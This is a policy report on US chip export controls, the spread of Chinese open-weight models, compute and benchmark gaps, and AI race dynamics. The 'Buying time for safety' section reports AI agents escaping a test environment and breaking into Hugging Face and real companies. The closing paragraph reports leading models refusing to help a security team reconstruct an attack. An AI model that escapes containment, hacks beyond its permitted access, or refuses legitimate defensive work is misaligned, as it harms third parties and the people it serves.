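Companies choose these models mainly for their price, and because they can adapt them to their own data and get results close enough to the best. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, while Fable 5 cost $50, according to Fortune (2026). For an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the output would cost:

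80 million tokens × $3.48 per million = $278 a day
80 million tokens × $50 per million = $4,000 a day

Over a year, that is about $102,000 compared with $1.46 million. The difference in cost is smaller for most companies, because few need the most expensive American model to answer questions about a booking. But a cheaper hosted model still doesn't give them weights they can modify and keep.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies blames companies for ignoring security to save money. The chairs partly blame the lack of a good American alternative. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Meta had released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August and openly described using distillation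 to train it. IANS reports that the chairs want a national program to build more downloadable American models because they found no American model that combined price, performance and flexibility as well as the Chinese ones do.

### Whether restricting American models protects a lead

After the June order took Fable 5 offline, Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the opening it gave Chinese rivals. A customer who has just lost a hosted model has an obvious reason to want one that nobody can switch off. The best available usage data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers send requests to models from many developers. Chinese models' share of the tokens used there by American companies rose sharply:

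| Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Every week from February 8, 2026 to early July | At least 30% |
| Highest week in CNBC's count, published July 7 | 46% |
| July 2026, after the order ended | 58% to 63% |

The first three figures are from CNBC, as cited by Park in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*. For July, Fortune (2026) reports a record of 58% by the middle of the month, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week. These two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing, so part of the jump from 46% may come from different ways of counting.

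The share began rising months before the order, and Fable had been public for only three days when it went offline, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The share also stayed high after Fable returned. Lower prices and new Chinese models explain the longer trend better, though the shutdown may have added to it. Isolating the shutdown's effect would require weekly figures for foreign customers who used Claude before June, since they had the most reason to fear another order.

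OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. Many large companies buy directly from American developers or through cloud providers, and Airbnb's use of Qwen on rented servers would not appear in OpenRouter's data. Token counts overstate cheap models' share of revenue. If every Chinese token cost $3.48 per million and every American one cost $50, Chinese models with 58% of tokens would receive only about 9% of the spending.

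Defenders of restrictions can accept some lost sales if the restrictions slow Chinese developers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* that adoption can also help these developers, because using open models in Chinese factories and robots produces data they can use to improve the models. But Alibaba doesn't automatically get such data when Airbnb runs Qwen on servers Airbnb rents, so foreign adoption may help Chinese developers less than use inside China does.

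Restrictions on customers' nationality are also a poor way to stop distillation. The companies in the September advisory allegedly used proxies and false accounts to get around rules that already barred them, and a license requirement would not make those accounts easier to find. Restricting a dangerous model to known organizations would protect its answers better, but the developer would lose most of the model's customers. For models already on general sale, better detection and penalties for fraud would burden honest foreign companies less.

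Those companies also have reason to worry about Beijing, whose October draft could restrict the deployment of the largest Chinese models abroad. But neither government can recall a model that a company has already downloaded, whereas the company could lose access to a hosted American model.

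## Effects on the race for autonomous AI

Supporters of chip controls want to keep the United States ahead in AI that can act by itself. "Autonomous" has two meanings in this debate. An autonomous agent is a program that finishes a long task, such as repairing a company's software or breaking into its network, without a person guiding each step. An autonomous weapon, as the Pentagon defines it, is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The best agents need far more computing power than most weapons, so chip controls could slow China's development of agents but barely affect its weapons.

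David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in testimony supporting the controls that training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems all take large numbers of advanced chips. A country with fewer chips should therefore train weaker models and run fewer agents. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. There is strong evidence that China has fewer chips, but weaker evidence on how much this has held back Chinese models.

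### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies lower, at just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and reports that it had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71%.

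Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one.

None of these figures directly measures what Chinese laboratories use. If Alibaba rents chips in Malaysia, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, and a count by owner assigns them to the data center company. Smuggled chips add more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for China are a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Even if China's share were 20% rather than 10%, the United States would have more than three times as much computing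 power as China.

The computing gap between leading American and Chinese labs is smaller than the gap between the two countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Most AI chips probably don't serve frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Individual data centers differ more in computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's main AI site, in Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the shortfall comes largely from having fewer and less efficient chips.

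### What Chinese laboratories say about the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power was probably ten to a hundred times greater than China's, and that serving existing customers used up most of his team's resources. Leaders at Tencent and other firms have also called limited access to chips their main constraint, according to Feith.

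Executives may have other reasons to blame a shortage, such as excusing a disappointing model. DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, writing that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. This is the most direct public link between computing power and a weakness in a Chinese model, though DeepSeek did not say in the report how much of the shortfall came from export controls.

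The shortage also affects finished products. In November 2026, DeepSeek reportedly began limiting how much free users could use its service. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes daily caps, a limit on message length and an end to long conversations. Long conversations take more memory and computing power because the model has to store the earlier text and consult it for each new word. Agents that work for hours create the same problem. But American companies ration their services too, so usage limits alone don't show that DeepSeek is worse off than its competitors.

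### Training one model and running many agents

A laboratory can make unlimited copies of a trained model, but each running copy needs its own chips. A chip shortage can therefore limit how many agents China runs, even if those agents are good.

Parrack separates the effect of computing power on research from its effect on the number of agents a country can run. Research speeds up less than proportionally, because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The number of agents grows roughly in proportion, so if two countries have equally good models, the one with nine times the computing power can run about nine times as many agents.

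The difference grows if both countries spend the same amount on research. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, and the United States has nine units and matches that half. The ratio of what they have left for running agents is:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

The calculation treats American research as a single project. If four American laboratories each spent half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14. At either ratio, a Chinese laboratory could build an agent that matches the best American one on a test but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies on a research problem or a cyberattack.

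Chinese developers can narrow this difference by reducing the computing power each agent needs. Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's design, including one that uses only part of the model for each word and another that reduces the computing needed for long texts. Open weights also move much of the computing outside China. An American company that runs a Chinese model on servers in the United States uses none of China's chips. The shortage therefore limits how many agents China can run more than how widely the world uses Chinese models.

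### How far behind Chinese agents are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures their autonomy by time horizon, which is the length of software task an agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. In preliminary tests, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as autonomous as the best models of late 2024, a gap of half a year or a little more. That comparison is now old, and results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same tasks would be the most useful evidence about the current gap.

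The size of a gap in months also depends on how fast the field is moving. If time horizons double at a steady rate, a lag translates into this ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. If horizons doubled every four months, the same lag would limit it to tasks half as long. The gap in what agents can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

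**Broad measures.** Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, maintains a Progress Index for comparing models over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to find the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open-weight model's score:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
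| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3.1 Pro's lag was 52 days when Moonshot first sold access to it on October 23 and 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. It then grew to 93 only because another 29 days had passed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) therefore misreads the 93-day figure when it says that Kimi reached this level "within 93 days".

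Raschka's method compares only public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The method also leaves out closed-weight Chinese models. Epoch AI used a different index and found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

The gap between Chinese and American models can change quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot's model came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, EconoTimes reports. The gap grew because American companies had released better models, and it will shrink again if a stronger Chinese model comes out.

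K3.1 Pro comes closest to the American models on some coding tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent tasks that it must complete by typing commands into a computer. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on it and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. The 0.7-point difference is too small to tell us much about which model is better at programming.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind the leading ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for the kinds of questions in a public test, and some of those questions may end up in training data. The private results are more relevant to a company that wants an agent for unfamiliar work.

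Tests of hacking ability show a wider gap, and they matter because attackers can immediately use an agent that hacks without help. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap somewhat lower in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, finding that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

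AISI and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, then jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code to measure how far a model gets toward a working attack. K3 scored far below the leading American models, which averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from this one benchmark.

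Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favorable to K3. The security company tested whether agents could sustain a long attack, recover from mistakes and turn early findings into results. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's hardest set of scenarios. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 did so later in the year. K3 seems closer to the American models in persistence than in writing the most difficult exploits.

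### What the gap reveals about the controls

American models may lead for reasons unrelated to export controls. American laboratories were already ahead before the first general chip controls in October 2022. They also earn far more. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang adds that American companies use this money to recruit talented engineers, many of them from China.

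In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the planned 2026 spending of the four largest American cloud companies at $650 billion.

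A lack of capital cannot fully explain the gap, because Chinese internet companies have ordered far more Nvidia chips than they could get. Supply limits them more than money does. A start-up such as Moonshot may be short of both. The controls can also reduce revenue, since a company that lacks chips has to turn away customers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much from a lack of capital.

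Amazon can buy the best chips without an export license and has much more computing power than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. Amazon may have put less effort into an open model than Moonshot did, but the result still shows that plentiful chips alone do not produce a leading model.

A narrow gap between American and Chinese models is also poor evidence that the controls have failed. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the best American systems. After Kimi K3 arrived in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. DeepSeek's R1 had drawn a similar reaction in January 2025, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says it led to a reassessment of assumptions about the race. But DeepSeek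 had trained R1's base model on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so R1's success mostly showed that the first export rule was weak.

The effect of the controls should be judged against how China would have done without them, and it might have caught up or moved ahead. The controls were never complete, since Chinese laboratories could rent chips abroad, use smuggled ones and train on the outputs of American models. A small gap between American and Chinese models might therefore mean that chips matter less than American officials think, or that Chinese laboratories got enough of them anyway.

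Parrack's estimate of research speed allows a rough test. If American laboratories do research 1.9 times as fast, Chinese ones should make this much progress in a year, measured in months of American progress:

12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months

The estimate implies that the gap should widen by almost six months a year, but AISI's figures show it narrowing on cyber tasks, and K3.1 Pro was closer to the leaders at its release than K3 had been. The estimate could be wrong. It also assumes that both sides have equally capable AI and do original research. A laboratory that is behind can learn from the leader's published methods and copy some skills by distillation, so it needs less computing power to reach a level that another laboratory has already reached.

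The next year should be more informative, because the November rule will limit rented chips just as American developers are making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as losing access to both at once. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months. If it does, it will be difficult to tell how much each cause contributed. A better test of the rule's effect would compare Chinese laboratories that relied heavily on rented chips with those that mostly used their own.

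There is already a little evidence on distillation. 佘 notes that Chinese developers released no flagship model for more than two months after K3, while American companies strengthened their defenses against copying. Critics took this gap as a sign that Chinese progress depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro then came out in October with much better scores, which 佘 treats as a counterexample. The release counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, though Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the defenses improved.

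### Chips and models in the Chinese military

China's armed forces have bought American AI chips, but the documented numbers are small. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Those purchases came before the general chip controls. In January 2024, Reuters reported on tenders from after the controls took effect. A military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and later one H100, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university on the US Entity List, had bought six A100s to train a model.

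Tenders miss some military use, because China publishes only some of them and a contractor can use chips that it bought for civilian work. They can also overstate military use, since a tender may never lead to a delivery. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) makes the much larger claim that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. It doesn't give the military's share, and no public record supports one anywhere near $10 billion.

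China's military has also used open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned weapons maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle running on DeepSeek's model, which the company said could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. The company's demonstration doesn't establish that the vehicle works in battle or can choose targets.

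Chip controls can do little to prevent this kind of use. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so a command staff could run the model on a single machine. Serving thousands of people would require many more servers, but a few are easy to divert and hard for BIS to find.

### Why drones need so little

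A drone that recognizes a vehicle and steers toward it uses a much smaller model than an agent that writes software. YOLOv8x, the largest version of a popular family of object-detection models, needs about 258 billion operations to examine one image. At 30 images a second, that comes to:

258 billion × 30 = 7.7 trillion operations per second

Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, can perform about 137 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. The Jetson's TPP is therefore about 1,100, far below the main control threshold of 4,800. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found a Chinese-made computer with a Jetson Orin module in a Russian attack drone that searched for targets by itself. BIS can still restrict sales of such parts to known military users, but factories and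 hobbyists around the world also buy them.

Training a detector is cheap too. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as examining it. Suppose a developer trains YOLOv8x on 118,000 images, the size of a common public collection, and goes through them 500 times:

258 billion × 3 × 118,000 × 500 = 4.6 × 10^19 operations

One H200 using 16-bit numbers, which halves its top speed, could do this in about 13 hours. The abandoned US control on model weights began at 10^26 operations, about two million times as many. A reliable weapon would need more data and extensive testing, much of it in the field, but no limit on data center chips could prevent a country from developing one.

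Some military work requires large amounts of computing power, such as searching satellite images of a whole continent every day or training drone swarms in millions of simulated battles. Cyber operations are the closest link between autonomous agents and military force, because an intelligence service could use agents to attack many networks at once. Parrack argues that nine times the computing power would let the United States assign several defending agents to every Chinese attacker. That assumes defense and attack require about the same computing power per agent, which is doubtful because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw.

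### Buying time for safety

One argument for the controls is that they give developers time to make autonomous agents safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its programs had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests and found three in which Claude had hacked a real company (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). The programs were doing the tasks their developers had set, but the developers had failed to keep them isolated.

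After these incidents, several technology leaders, including Amodei, called for slower development. Parrack accepts the safety case and asks whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. The proposal is to slow research on frontier models, perhaps by capping the computing power laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy finished models. Parrack thinks the United States could keep up because its advantage in chips would last longer than a lead of a few months in model quality. An American laboratory could match its Chinese competitor's research with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

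On this argument, the controls preserve the advantage in chips, which gives laboratories time to be cautious. That time helps only if they use it, and for most of the past four years they have raced each other instead. American companies released several flagship models in September and October 2026. OpenAI paused training and canceled a release over safety concerns that autumn, but Parrack counts both among the harms of moving too fast. Any one company would find it difficult to slow down voluntarily, because its main competitors are also American and have the same access to chips.

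The lead also depends on how well American laboratories protect their models. Parrack warns that China could close most of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, and that American developers are not on course to protect them from a determined government. If that is right, some of the effort Washington puts into tracking chips would be better spent on protecting models. More broadly, CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that restrictions might buy time but calls for investment in talent, education and research infrastructure to make use of it.

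### Intensifying the race

Critics reply that the controls make the race more dangerous. By restricting chips, the United States signals to China that it considers advanced AI decisive and intends to keep China behind. This gives Chinese leaders more reason to fund domestic chips and less reason to trust an American proposal for common safety rules. American companies can also cite the rivalry to argue against regulation at home.

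The worry is greatest if AI begins to improve itself, because a country might then think that even a short lead would become permanent, and treat any pause as a defeat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts this possibility at the center of the current debate over controls. It compares a transactional policy toward China with strict enforcement, and Rhodium considers a policy between the two more likely than either.

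Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyzed a race of this kind mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team can skip safety precautions to finish sooner. The danger is greater when the teams are more hostile to one another and when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Chip controls raise the danger by increasing hostility, but they may also lower it by putting the leader so far ahead that it can take precautions without losing its lead and its rival gains little by skipping them.

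Conditions in late 2026 fit the dangerous case better than the safe one. A lag of two to four months in public models is short compared with the time needed to test a new system thoroughly, and both sides know roughly where the other stands. Chinese developers have also released capable models with weak protections. AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits, and CAISI found the same of GLM-5.2. The controls didn't necessarily cause this, because developers release open weights for commercial reasons and users can remove the safeguards.

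The race would exist without export controls. China was investing in chip independence long before 2022, and the largest American companies compete as hard with one another as with Chinese firms. Brookings questions whether the two countries are running the same race, since Chinese policymakers put more weight on cheap models and on using AI in factories and services. If the two countries do have different goals, controls on the best chips may provoke China less than critics fear, and may also do less to hold back the uses Beijing cares about most.

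On the available evidence, the controls probably reduce the number of agents China can run, and they may have kept Chinese models a few months further behind. The extra time improves safety only if American developers slow down or use it for better testing and security. Loosening the controls would not obviously make the race less intense either, unless the United States got something in return, such as a mutually verifiable agreement on testing dangerous models.

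### What 18 days without Fable and Mythos changed

The June order might have helped China catch up, because it interrupted American access to American agents. Cain presents the release of Kimi K3, fifteen days after Fable 5 returned, as a sign of how fragile the American lead is. But Moonshot could not have trained a model of that size in the time Fable 5 was offline.

Raschka's figures are also evidence against a connection. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public. If Moonshot released them on July 27 as planned, K3 had matched a model that came out around April 23, seven weeks before the order. An 18-day delay to the best American model could not have affected how quickly K3 reached the level of that older model.

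The order could have slowed Anthropic's own research, because it also applied to the company's foreign employees. If all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for the full 18 days, the loss would have equaled about a fifth of K3's lag:

18 ÷ 95 = 19%

The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because Anthropic's American staff could keep working, its older models stayed online, and the order did not cover OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the loss.

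The 18-day export order did little to keep autonomous hacking out of reach. Attackers could still use other American models, and within weeks they could download K3. Defenders had the same alternatives. After the July break-in, when the order had been over for three weeks, Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because of their safeguards against hacking. Cain reports that the team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines.
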